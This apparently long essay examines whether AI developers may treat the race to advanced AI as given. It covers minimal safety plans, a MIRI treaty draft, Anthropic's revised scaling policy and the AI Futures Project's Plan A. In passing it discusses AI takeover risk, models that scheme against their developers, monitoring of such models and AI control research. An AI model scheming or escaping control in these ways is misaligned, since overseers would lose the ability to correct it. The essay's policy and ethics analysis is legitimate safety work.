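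Grace replied that even a developer with reckless rivals may do better by not racing. She built a spreadsheet model with two developers, a careful one and a rival that puts everything into capabilities. In the model, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival would make somewhat worse use of a victory. If the careful developer works only on safety, it gives up any chance of winning, but half of its safety work benefits the rival. With these numbers, it should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as possible is worth more than a dangerous victory of its own. Grace admitted that the model was probably not very good. The result also depends on the rival using the research, an adoption problem that every minimal plan has.

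In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty to slow AI development. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern the agreement through an executive council. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Several existing models exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

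Inspectors could check compliance because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few suppliers can make. Members would locate the existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. They would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that stayed out would face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of their projects. The draft doesn't depend on knowing whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because inspections would give each side the confidence it needs in the first case and penalties would change the payoffs in the second.

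The treaty depends on governments wanting it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist, and they repeat this in the version they published in July 2026. They also acknowledge that the world would go without some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They add that waiting makes the treaty harder to enforce, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

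Scher and colleagues think the United States could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. Neither would be long enough for them, because they want to wait until superintelligence is safe, potentially for decades. But their estimates are more encouraging for people with smaller ambitions, since six months is twice what Hobbhahn asked of his imaginary company, and two years would take a developer well into the range of Greenblatt's Plan B.

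Scher and colleagues want a text to be ready when world leaders ask for one, just as Hobbhahn wanted a plan to be ready for a company in a hurry. Hobbhahn's rule that a scenario deserves a plan if its chance is above 10% applies to both situations. It also applies to the wide range between three months and several decades, where most of the 2026 proposals fall. If Congress passed something like Amodei's waiting period, a developer that had prepared only for three months would have extra time but no plan for using it. A minimal plan can allow for this with little extra work by including the measures its writers left out for lack of time, listed in the order a company should add them if it gets another three months or another year.

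## Deciding who may take the race as given

Whether a planner can take the race as given depends on who the planner is. An outside researcher can't stop a company, but a company can stop itself, and a government can stop several companies. A researcher can therefore honestly write a minimal plan that assumes the race will continue, but the chief executive who reads it may have no right to make that assumption.

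### What each speaker can stop

Hobbhahn had no say in whether anybody stopped racing, so he could assume that nobody would. A nurse who gives clean needles to heroin users reasons in the same way. She expects her patients to inject no matter what she does, and clean needles will spare some of them an infection. A patient who says "I'm going to inject anyway" can't use the same reasoning, because he is announcing a decision he could still change, while she is predicting what somebody else will do.

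The ten worried employees in Shlegeris's example are nearly in the nurse's position. They can't make their company stop, so they may take its decision to continue as given and plan around it. But each of them can stop contributing, so an engineer who helps train the next model can't take his own part in it as given.

When the leaders of a frontier developer say that the race will go on, they tend to conflate two claims. One is that their rivals would continue if they stopped, which is a forecast and may well be correct. The other is that their own company will continue, which is their decision. Good evidence for the forecast doesn't settle that decision, because a company might have reason to stop even if its rivals didn't.

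Governments can treat less of the race as given than companies can. The United States could halt every American developer by law, so it can't treat competition between OpenAI and Anthropic as fixed. It can't give orders to Chinese companies, but it can negotiate with the Chinese government, which does. A president who rules out any international limit, as Trump did in November, can't cite the lack of an agreement as a reason to race. Britain is closer to the researcher's position, since it can regulate what American companies sell there but can't stop them from training models in the United States.

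| Speaker | What the speaker can stop | What the speaker may take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Only their own work | The pace of every developer, apart from small effects of persuasion |
| Employee | Their own part in the project | The leaders' decision, once they have tried to change it |
| Leaders of a frontier developer | Their company's training and releases | What rivals will do, as far as the evidence supports it |
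| US government | Every American developer | Chinese development, as far as diplomacy can't change it |
| US and Chinese governments together | Nearly every frontier developer | Very little |

The same plan can belong in a different row depending on who states it. If a researcher's plan begins with "assume that the company won't stop", that assumption becomes an excuse when the company's leaders adopt it.

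### What a company should do if it won't stop

A developer might accept all this and still say that it must follow a minimal plan because it isn't going to stop. Philosophers call this kind of duty a contrary-to-duty obligation: it tells people what to do given that they won't do what they should. Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that such duties are surprisingly hard to reason about. His example has four statements:

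1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The statements sound consistent, but in the standard logic of obligation, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

Patricia Greenspan proposed one solution in *Conditional Oughts and Hypothetical Imperatives* (1975). On her view, Jones has a duty to go as long as he still can, and "if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them" gives him an actual duty to keep quiet only once it is too late to go.

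Suppose a developer ought to stop, and that if it doesn't, it ought to follow the minimal plan. An outside researcher can treat the company's refusal to stop as settled and work on the plan, but the company can't treat its own refusal that way while it is able to stop. It can say that continuing with the plan would be better than continuing without it, but this doesn't cancel its duty to stop, just as Jones's silence doesn't make up for his staying at home.

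Greenspan's rule is harder to apply when the refusal lies in the future, because a company has to prepare now for a decision it will make later. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a case like this in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In their example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing would prevent him. That would be the worst result, because the editor would find someone else to do a reasonable job if he declined.

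Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline because of what he would actually do after accepting. Possibilists think he should accept because accepting is part of the best thing he can do, and his laziness doesn't excuse him from doing it.

A developer can face the same choice. Suppose its safety staff have a year to prepare either for a long pause or for a minimal plan. With invented figures, the risk of AI takeover is 2% if they prepare for a pause and the company pauses, 15% if they prepare the minimal plan and the company carries on, and 25% if they prepare for a pause that never comes. A possibilist would tell the company to prepare for the pause. An actualist who was sure that the leaders would not go through with it would tell the company to prepare the minimal plan.

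Both views have awkward implications. The possibilist's advice leads to a foreseeable 25% risk if the leaders lose their nerve. Actualism requires less of a company the more reckless the company expects to be. But actualism doesn't excuse the recklessness. Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to accept the review and write it, even though he ought not to accept it. In the same way, an actualist can tell the developer to prepare the minimal plan while condemning it for refusing to pause. So neither view supports a developer's claim that it only has to follow the plan.

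The two views don't conflict when someone is planning around another person's choices. If the professor's friend knows he will never write the review, she should suggest another reviewer, and a possibilist can agree. This is why Hobbhahn and Shlegeris didn't need to take a side. The head of a company's safety team doesn't need to either, if the chief executive makes the decision and won't change it.

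In practice, nobody is sure what the leaders will do. If *p* is the chance that the company pauses after preparing to, the risk is 2% × *p* + 25% × (1 − *p*), which is below 15% when *p* is above about 43%. An outsider has to estimate *p*, but the leaders can also raise it. They could give an outside body the power to block a training run, or warn investors that a pause may come. Douglas Portmore and some other philosophers therefore ask what a person can ensure now by forming the right intentions. A company that expects to abandon a planned pause, and still refuses to commit itself in advance, can hardly call its later failure to pause bad luck.

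### When every developer gives the same reason

We have assumed so far that the developer ought to stop. Its leaders may disagree, arguing that somebody else would build the same AI anyway. Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist may agree that nobody should do the work, but he expects another scientist to do it if he refuses.

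Glover took the defence seriously, because he thought that consequences matter and that one person's refusal sometimes has none. But he showed how badly a similar defence can go wrong. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice one missing bean. So each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, and they leave pleased, believing that none of them has harmed anyone, although the villagers are as hungry as before.

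He concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when the share is too small to notice. He also argued that they should consider their influence on others, since refusing may encourage others to refuse and taking part may make it easier for others to join in.

Dividing up the harm works for beans, but it fits the weapons scientist less well, because his replacement would do the whole job. Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit replied that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

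Frontier developers can be in this situation. Suppose three are within a month of each other and a fourth is nine months behind. If only the leader stops, it delays the most advanced AI by a month at most. If only the second or third stops, there is no delay. Each of the three can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. But if all three stop, the delay is about nine months, unless the fourth speeds up. Adding up the delays each could achieve alone would miss at least eight of those months.

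Whether a company may take the race as given depends on why its rivals would carry on. If OpenAI races because it expects Anthropic to, and Anthropic races because it expects OpenAI to, each forecast is true only because the other company has made the same one, and together they could change that. As in the stag hunt, the companies can get out of this situation if each offers to stop when the others do and lets somebody check. If one rival would race whatever the rest did, the others are right to expect it to race. They then have to ask how far behind it is and whether a government could stop it.

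Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that a small chance of tipping the result can be reason enough to act. Suppose a developer's pause would cut the risk by ten percentage points if its rivals followed, but raise it by one point if they didn't, because a careless company would take the lead. The pause would be worth trying if the chance of their following was above one in eleven. With only a few companies at the frontier, a developer can't assume that its chance of influencing the others is as negligible as that of one shopper among millions.

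### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once promised something close to a unilateral pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which implicitly required the company to pause training if it got ahead of its own safety procedures.

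Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

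Anthropic claims that stopping alone could make the world less safe, not that it is unable to stop. This is a better argument than "we won't stop, so we need a plan". In April, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A company is entitled to forecast what its rivals will do, but the forecast needs evidence. The policy gives a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how much less safe the world would be. Anthropic also concedes that the situation has not yet arisen, though it considers it likely enough to prepare for.

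Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies into better safeguards and to try out rules that governments could later adopt. The old policy achieved some of this, and he credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been.

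But he believed that the next levels of the old policy would probably require Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without a pause that might itself last years. Declaring a model dangerous enough to trigger a pause could have been extremely damaging, he said, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models were not that dangerous. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone.

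Karnofsky argues against stopping alone because a company may lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused at that stage would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to offer a draw.

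He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, at least part of Anthropic's forecast doesn't depend on everyone reasoning in the same way. But this makes a stronger case for government action than for carrying on, since only a government could make those companies stop. Williams and Freund draw the same conclusion in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by March 2026. Amodei's proposals later that year went some way towards this.

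Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They add that the old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They say Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. They worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks by then, will loosen their own promises.

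Critics commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angrier. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Another thought Anthropic had broken a promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

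A different commenter objected that Karnofsky had treated weak political will as a fact about the world, when frontier developers help to create it. The commenter argued that developers should tell the public loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Another reader cited Karnofsky's own remark that AI risk can't be left up to the companies, and asked what he and Anthropic were doing about it. A defender pointed to the new policy, since publishing risks and inviting outside evaluators can help to bring about independent audits and legislation. That may be so, but a company can do both without telling the public that a pause is possible. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) lists an anti-regulatory political climate among the reasons for the change. A company with that much influence over the debate can cite the climate as an obstacle, but it also has to account for its own part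 in it.

The pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments is a good reason to change the policy. It arises because the company judges its own models and stands to lose from an unfavourable verdict, not because of what rivals do. Dropping the pause removes this pressure, but an independent assessor would also reduce it while leaving the pause in place.

Two promises to delay remain from Anthropic's old pledge. Both concern models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety. It doesn't promise to delay in a close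 race with careless rivals, or when it can't tell what its rivals are doing.

Suppose two evenly matched developers both adopted these rules. If both were already careful, the rules could keep them that way, because each would have to stay as careful as the other. But neither would have to do anything if both were careless. To improve that situation, one of them would have to act first, or both would have to promise to stop once the other made the same promise.

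### Letting others pass

A leading developer could also stop making its models more capable, accept that its rivals will overtake it, and move all its resources to safety and to preparing the handoff to AI. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, the rough draft for a responsible company in Greenblatt's Plan C, calls this "self immolation". The developer could then give the results to whichever company builds the more powerful systems. Giving up its lead would also send governments and competitors a signal that is hard to dismiss as marketing.

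The main argument against stopping is that competitors might fail to implement the safety methods even if they received them. The roadmap warns that this argument may be self-serving and that a company should be cautious about making it. A developer that believes nobody else can be trusted with its safety research has a reason to stay ahead, and staying ahead is also worth a great deal of money.

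The company can test this belief before it has to decide. It can publish a safety method and see whether rivals adopt it, or lend them engineers to help install it. Google DeepMind's use of Redwood Research's work on AI control suggests that companies will adopt some safety methods developed elsewhere, although DeepMind had wanted to monitor its models anyway.

The roadmap also calls it unlikely that any company would choose to fall behind, because chief executives will push to stay ahead. A researcher can use this forecast when deciding what to write, but a chief executive can't offer it as a reason to stay ahead, because it is only a prediction about his own behaviour.

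Despite these doubts, the writers think it quite plausible that people will one day regard stopping as the obviously right choice. They compare it with refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the Nazis would have replaced anyone who refused. The comparison is severe, and a developer could answer that it takes part to reduce the harm. That answer succeeds only if its presence does reduce the harm, and the writers warned against self-serving arguments on this point.

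### When the reason expires

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. His reason for racing depended on a particular rival, so it could stop being true. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that by late 1944 the war in Europe looked likely to end before the Americans finished their bomb, and he learned that Germany had abandoned its own project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

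Other scientists had joined for the same reason and stayed. When Rotblat later asked why, the reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Their original reason for joining no longer applied, and they had found new reasons to stay without having to decide whether they would have joined for those.

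Rotblat's own record was less simple than the legend. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he could see from the beginning that his presence wasn't really justified, but he stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. They had given up on building a bomb long before he heard about it, so he spent part of his time at Los Alamos racing against a project that no longer existed. People may do the same whenever they can't see what their rival is doing.

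William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, takes Rotblat as one of his role models. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he counts people as racing when they think the world is better off if they win, and therefore do something that would otherwise be bad. He wants anyone who is racing to write down when they would stop and to plan how they would do it. Two of the conditions for stopping are that the lead has grown so large that the racer no longer needs to go faster, and that the racer or the rival has changed so that it matters less who wins. He doesn't expect an AI company to send everyone home when it stops, since they could work on making its existing models reliable instead of building more capable ones.

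He also thinks racers have a duty to keep checking how close the race is. A rival a few months behind may have got there by copying the leader, and might not overtake if the leader stopped. Anyone who cites China as the reason to race should follow the construction of Chinese data centres rather than rely on a rough guess about what China might build. He wants racers to try alternatives seriously too, including diplomacy that will probably fail, because talks take few resources compared with a race and can't succeed if nobody starts them.

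The same test works for minimal plans. Hobbhahn could state at the top of his plan that it assumes no law will slow developers down and no company is willing to wait more than three months, and say when he will next check those assumptions. If either fails, he should revise the plan to use the extra time. A company can't treat its own unwillingness to wait as a given, so it has to list different events. It might promise to reconsider if its lead passes six months, if its closest rivals accept inspections, or if the rival it fears most turns out to be further behind than it thought.

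Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead is a published condition of this kind, although it applies only to very capable models and ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Karnofsky has gone further in a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, which he says he may adapt for publication. He has little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a firm commitment, but even a non-binding list would let outsiders ask the company whether its reason for racing still holds.

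## Checking whether the plan strengthens the race it assumes

A planner who writes "nobody will stop racing" may be assuming a race, as Hobbhahn did, or predicting one, and only a prediction can be mistaken. The sentence may also help cause a race, depending on what people do after reading it, which the writer may never find out. Somebody who quotes Hobbhahn in a briefing can easily drop the word "assume" and make his assumption read as a prediction.

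The argument for minimal plans includes the premise that writing the plan doesn't make better outcomes much less likely. This premise could be false even if every measure in the plan worked, because the plan might convince governments that a slowdown was hopeless.

### When a forecast makes itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton described how this could happen in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a bank is sound until its depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and since no bank can pay everyone at once, it fails. The belief was false at first and became true because people acted on it. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict.

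A minimal plan can work like the rumour only if someone with influence over the race reads or hears about it, becomes more convinced that the race will continue, and then races harder or negotiates less. A chief executive who was already certain of the race won't become more certain after reading a researcher's assumption. If the race would have continued regardless, the plan's assumption was correct and not self-fulfilling. A critic who calls a plan self-fulfilling therefore has to believe that the race could have slowed without it.

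The effect also depends on which of Grace's two games the developers are in. Making the race look more certain changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can change what developers do in a stag hunt. In her stag hunt, a developer would hold back only if it was at least 80% sure that its rival would too. A document that lowered its confidence from 83% to 78% could therefore start a race, but one that lowered it from 40% to 35% would make no difference, because the developer would already be racing. So people who hope that developers could reassure each other into stopping have the most reason to worry about talk of a race.

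Merton thought institutions could stop self-fulfilling prophecies. Bank runs became much rarer in the United States after the government began to insure deposits, because depositors no longer had to act on rumours. Inspections could similarly reduce the need for AI developers to act on rumours about their rivals.

### What the evidence on race talk amounts to

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of a real race and of someone winning it. They argued that the talk alone could create a climate of fear, make careful discussion harder and start a real race, so they wanted people to describe AI as a shared priority for the common good instead. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was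 racing to superintelligence, and that Americans who insisted it was might help to start such a race.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a historical parallel. Many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The mistaken belief probably contributed to that buildup, but the air force and the manufacturers had other reasons to want the missiles.

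None of this measures the effect of race talk on AI development. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer an argument, and the missile gap is a single case with several possible causes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a minimal safety plan makes officials or executives more willing to race. Most of the talk that worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had a much larger audience than a technical forum post. Still, a small organisation can sometimes reach powerful people. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

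### Measures that the assumptions rule out

A planner who assumes that governments will do nothing has little reason to include work that might get them to act. A reader named Akash pointed this out to Hobbhahn in a comment on *What's the short timeline plan?*. He added that he wasn't really criticising the post, and that the assumption was plausible and reasonable.

Akash instead sketched a plan built around governments. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials and help governments notice and respond to emergencies. They would work out who could best explain misalignment to senior policymakers, and have those people practise answering objections. They would also have designs ready for an international research centre or a government-run project, and ways to verify that companies and countries were following new rules. Laboratories would decide in advance whether,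 if one of them got far ahead, the others would join it or make a joint appeal to the government at some sacrifice to themselves.

He also thought people should be very unsure how the US government would react. ChatGPT had increased the government's involvement in AI more than many had expected, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had quickly led to the Patriot Act. Hobbhahn welcomed the suggestion and said he would love to read a plan that relied mainly on governance.

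This route doesn't require any politician to read the plan. If every technical planner assumes governments will be passive, nobody prepares the briefings, officials don't hear about the problem, and governments stay passive. The planners' forecast then looks correct, although they never tested it. The harm is small if other people do the missing work, as the MIRI researchers did when they drafted their treaty. Hobbhahn's plan also includes some of this work. He wanted researchers to turn their findings into vivid demonstrations for policymakers and voters, because these can make a distant problem feel urgent.

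Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) includes a long coordinated pause among the outcomes it aims for, but its assumptions make an early shutdown look unattractive. Like Shlegeris, Clymer wrote for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. He assumed that timelines are short and that Magma has competitors. He advised Magma to scale up its AI aggressively until AI was meaningfully speeding up its research. Before then, he wrote, Magma should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including raising awareness of the risks.

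On these assumptions, a developer that shuts down early gives up its influence shortly before it matters most, while its rivals carry on. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, or the rivals were willing to stop too, it would have much better reasons to shut down. Clymer's advice may be right if his assumptions hold, but it gives a company no way to check whether they do. The advice to "scale aggressively" depends on them most, so an executive who remembers only that part could misapply it.

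### People who could have worked on a slowdown

A plan can also draw skilled people away from alternatives. If most of the best people follow Greenblatt and concentrate on companies that have only a few months or a small team for safety work, fewer will work on international agreements.

A slowdown needs engineers as well as diplomats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants people who understand hardware to build devices that verify what a data centre is doing. According to 80,000 Hours, he also wants them to develop kits that restrict existing chips to serving customers, and tools that let inspectors check a company's work without learning its secrets. Some of the people who could build this technology could also build monitors for a scheming model.

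The loss depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose a minimal plan attracts ten engineers, eight of whom would have improved chatbots and two of whom would have built verification devices. The field of AI safety gains eight people, but if only twenty were working on verification, that work loses a tenth of its staff. Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting such technology ready would take one to two years, so losing even a few people could matter if a government suddenly wanted an agreement.

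No data show how many people minimal plans have moved in either direction. A funder could find out by asking applicants what they would do without the grant.

### Making a race look safe enough

A minimal plan can also make racing look manageable, and therefore more attractive. An executive who is nervous about the risk may feel better once there is a list of precautions.

A plan can strengthen the race it assumes even if nobody is misled. If good precautions really cut the chance of destruction from 50% to 20%, Grace's stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and developers who trusted each other no longer have a reason to hold back. The race is then safer but more likely, so whether the world is worse off depends on how likely the developers were to hold back without the plan.

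Climate researchers have tested a similar fear, that people will do less about their emissions if they hear about a technical fix. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to buy carbon offsets. Some first learned about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and they spent more on offsets than the others.

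One explanation is that people took the problem more seriously when they learned how drastic the remedy was. That is mildly reassuring about minimal plans, especially those whose writers admit how much danger remains. But the participants were members of the public spending small sums. A company that could earn billions by racing has a much stronger motive to treat a slightly reduced danger as a manageable one.

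### How a plan can weaken the race

The same plan may also make a slowdown more likely. A planner who describes a dangerous race can hope that the description leads people to slow down. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that defeats itself by changing people's behaviour.

One way is to gather evidence of danger. Hobbhahn wanted developers to tell others as soon as possible if a new training method produced a model whose reasoning nobody could follow. He thought people would be far more alarmed by a company that admitted it didn't understand the very good reasoner it had built than by one that could read its model's thoughts. Such an admission might persuade people who had ignored years of theoretical warnings. But the company has to share the evidence with outsiders. If the evidence only helps engineers repair the model and resume training, it may have the opposite effect.

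Plans can also gain time. Another reader of *What's the short timeline plan?* thought that if governments and the public became alarmed, the United States and China could realistically agree on a treaty in a few weeks to a year. That seems optimistic given how long treaties usually take, but if it is even partly right, Hobbhahn's three-month delay could provide valuable time for negotiation as well as safety research. The delay is less useful if the developer keeps the reason for it secret.

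The planner can also publish a frightening estimate of the risk that remains, as Shlegeris did in his preface. An official who reads that the recommended precautions leave a 10 to 20% chance of takeover has a reason to look for something better. But some readers may conclude that nothing can be done, or become so afraid of a rival's AI that they race harder, which is another reason to publish the figure together with an alternative people can work towards. Nobody has measured how often frightening figures have either effect for plans of this kind, so this too is a matter of judgment.

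### A slowdown and a race in the same project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that lays out a plan for slowing AI down. One of its supplements is a plan for a company that is still racing. According to the project's announcement, *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

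The scenario sets out five options for a US president, each labeled with a letter. Kokotajlo explained them to Lawfare in August. The labels resemble those in Greenblatt's earlier scheme, but Plan D here means racing at full speed.

| Plan | What the United States does | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months while trying to keep its lead | No |
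| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
| A | Develops AI cautiously, with each side checking the other | Yes |
| S | Shuts frontier development down | Yes |

Plan A depends on verification, since neither country trusts the other. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners think they could locate 98.5% of those existing chips. Nearly all the chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when development would pause at about the level of the best human experts. Developers would then use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

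The planners want the slowdown to last no longer than necessary, partly because they expect the deal to break down eventually. Like minimal plans, theirs could make the race faster. Both countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if it collapsed, they would resume the race with far more computing power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast.

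To prevent this, Plan A would build switches into the new data centres that let either country destroy them if the deal failed. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its new centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. AI Futures Project also published a discussion in which one contributor preferred to restrict the supply of chips from the start, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

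According to 80,000 Hours, the planners give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen, and he thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race goes on as it is. His 15% is within the range Shlegeris gave for his emergency plan, but the two differ on how hard alignment is.

### The roadmap for a racing company

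Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the scenario's six authors, also wrote the alignment roadmap for a responsible company in Plan C. They assume that the company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and that its leaders will slow down for several months. Even under these assumptions, they call an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

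For now, the company would prepare, until AI was speeding up its research as much as having its staff work three times as fast would. From then on, it would treat scheming as a serious danger and try to get useful safety work out of its models. It would keep making them more capable until they could do both AI research and safety research themselves, provided it could trust them. Then it would pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy before handing the work over.

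Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that a company that pauses this late may lose control of its models first, but they think a pause is more valuable later, when AI can do more of the safety work. A company looking for an excuse to keep scaling could quote this part of the roadmap and leave out the pause.

The roadmap as a whole does not endorse racing. It calls for the company to use its AI to buy more time throughout, in the hope of reaching a better plan than Plan C. The AI could improve the hardware used to verify agreements, search for secret projects, or help inspectors confirm that a rival is keeping its promise without revealing anything else. It could also produce demonstrations that make governments more willing to slow down. The roadmap also lists weapons that could threaten a rival's data centres, which Greenblatt and Larsen call dangerous. They might give the leading country more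 time, but its rival could take the weapons as proof that it has to catch up at once.

### Reactions to Plan A

The most relevant criticism came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and concerned the anti-race document. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo thinks the AI Futures Project inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China, and would prefer that it challenge the premise by pointing out that nobody wins a race if the winner loses control of its AI. Kokotajlo answered that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race, so his team tried to start from that view and show them a way out, but he conceded that Ngo might be right.

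A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that most politicians see AI and China as completely separate issues, and that the scenario assumes they will have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028. If officials already believe in the race, documents about it will hardly change their minds, and Kokotajlo's approach does little harm. If they don't, the AI Futures Project may be teaching them to see every limit on AI as a concession to China. Interviews with officials and their staff would help settle which is true.

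In the scenario, nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to be politically easier, and he thinks slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. If he is right, the scenario gave too much support to the idea that the United States can't act until China agrees.

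Other readers thought Plan A asked for too little. One wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, because a more efficient way to train AI could make limits on large data centres useless. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to stricter measures if the political will appeared and somebody could reduce their drawbacks, such as making it harder for the public to judge the risks. In the same AI Futures Project discussion, he said that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. So somebody who wants a complete shutdown can complain that even Plan A, which isn't a minimal plan, assumes too little political will.

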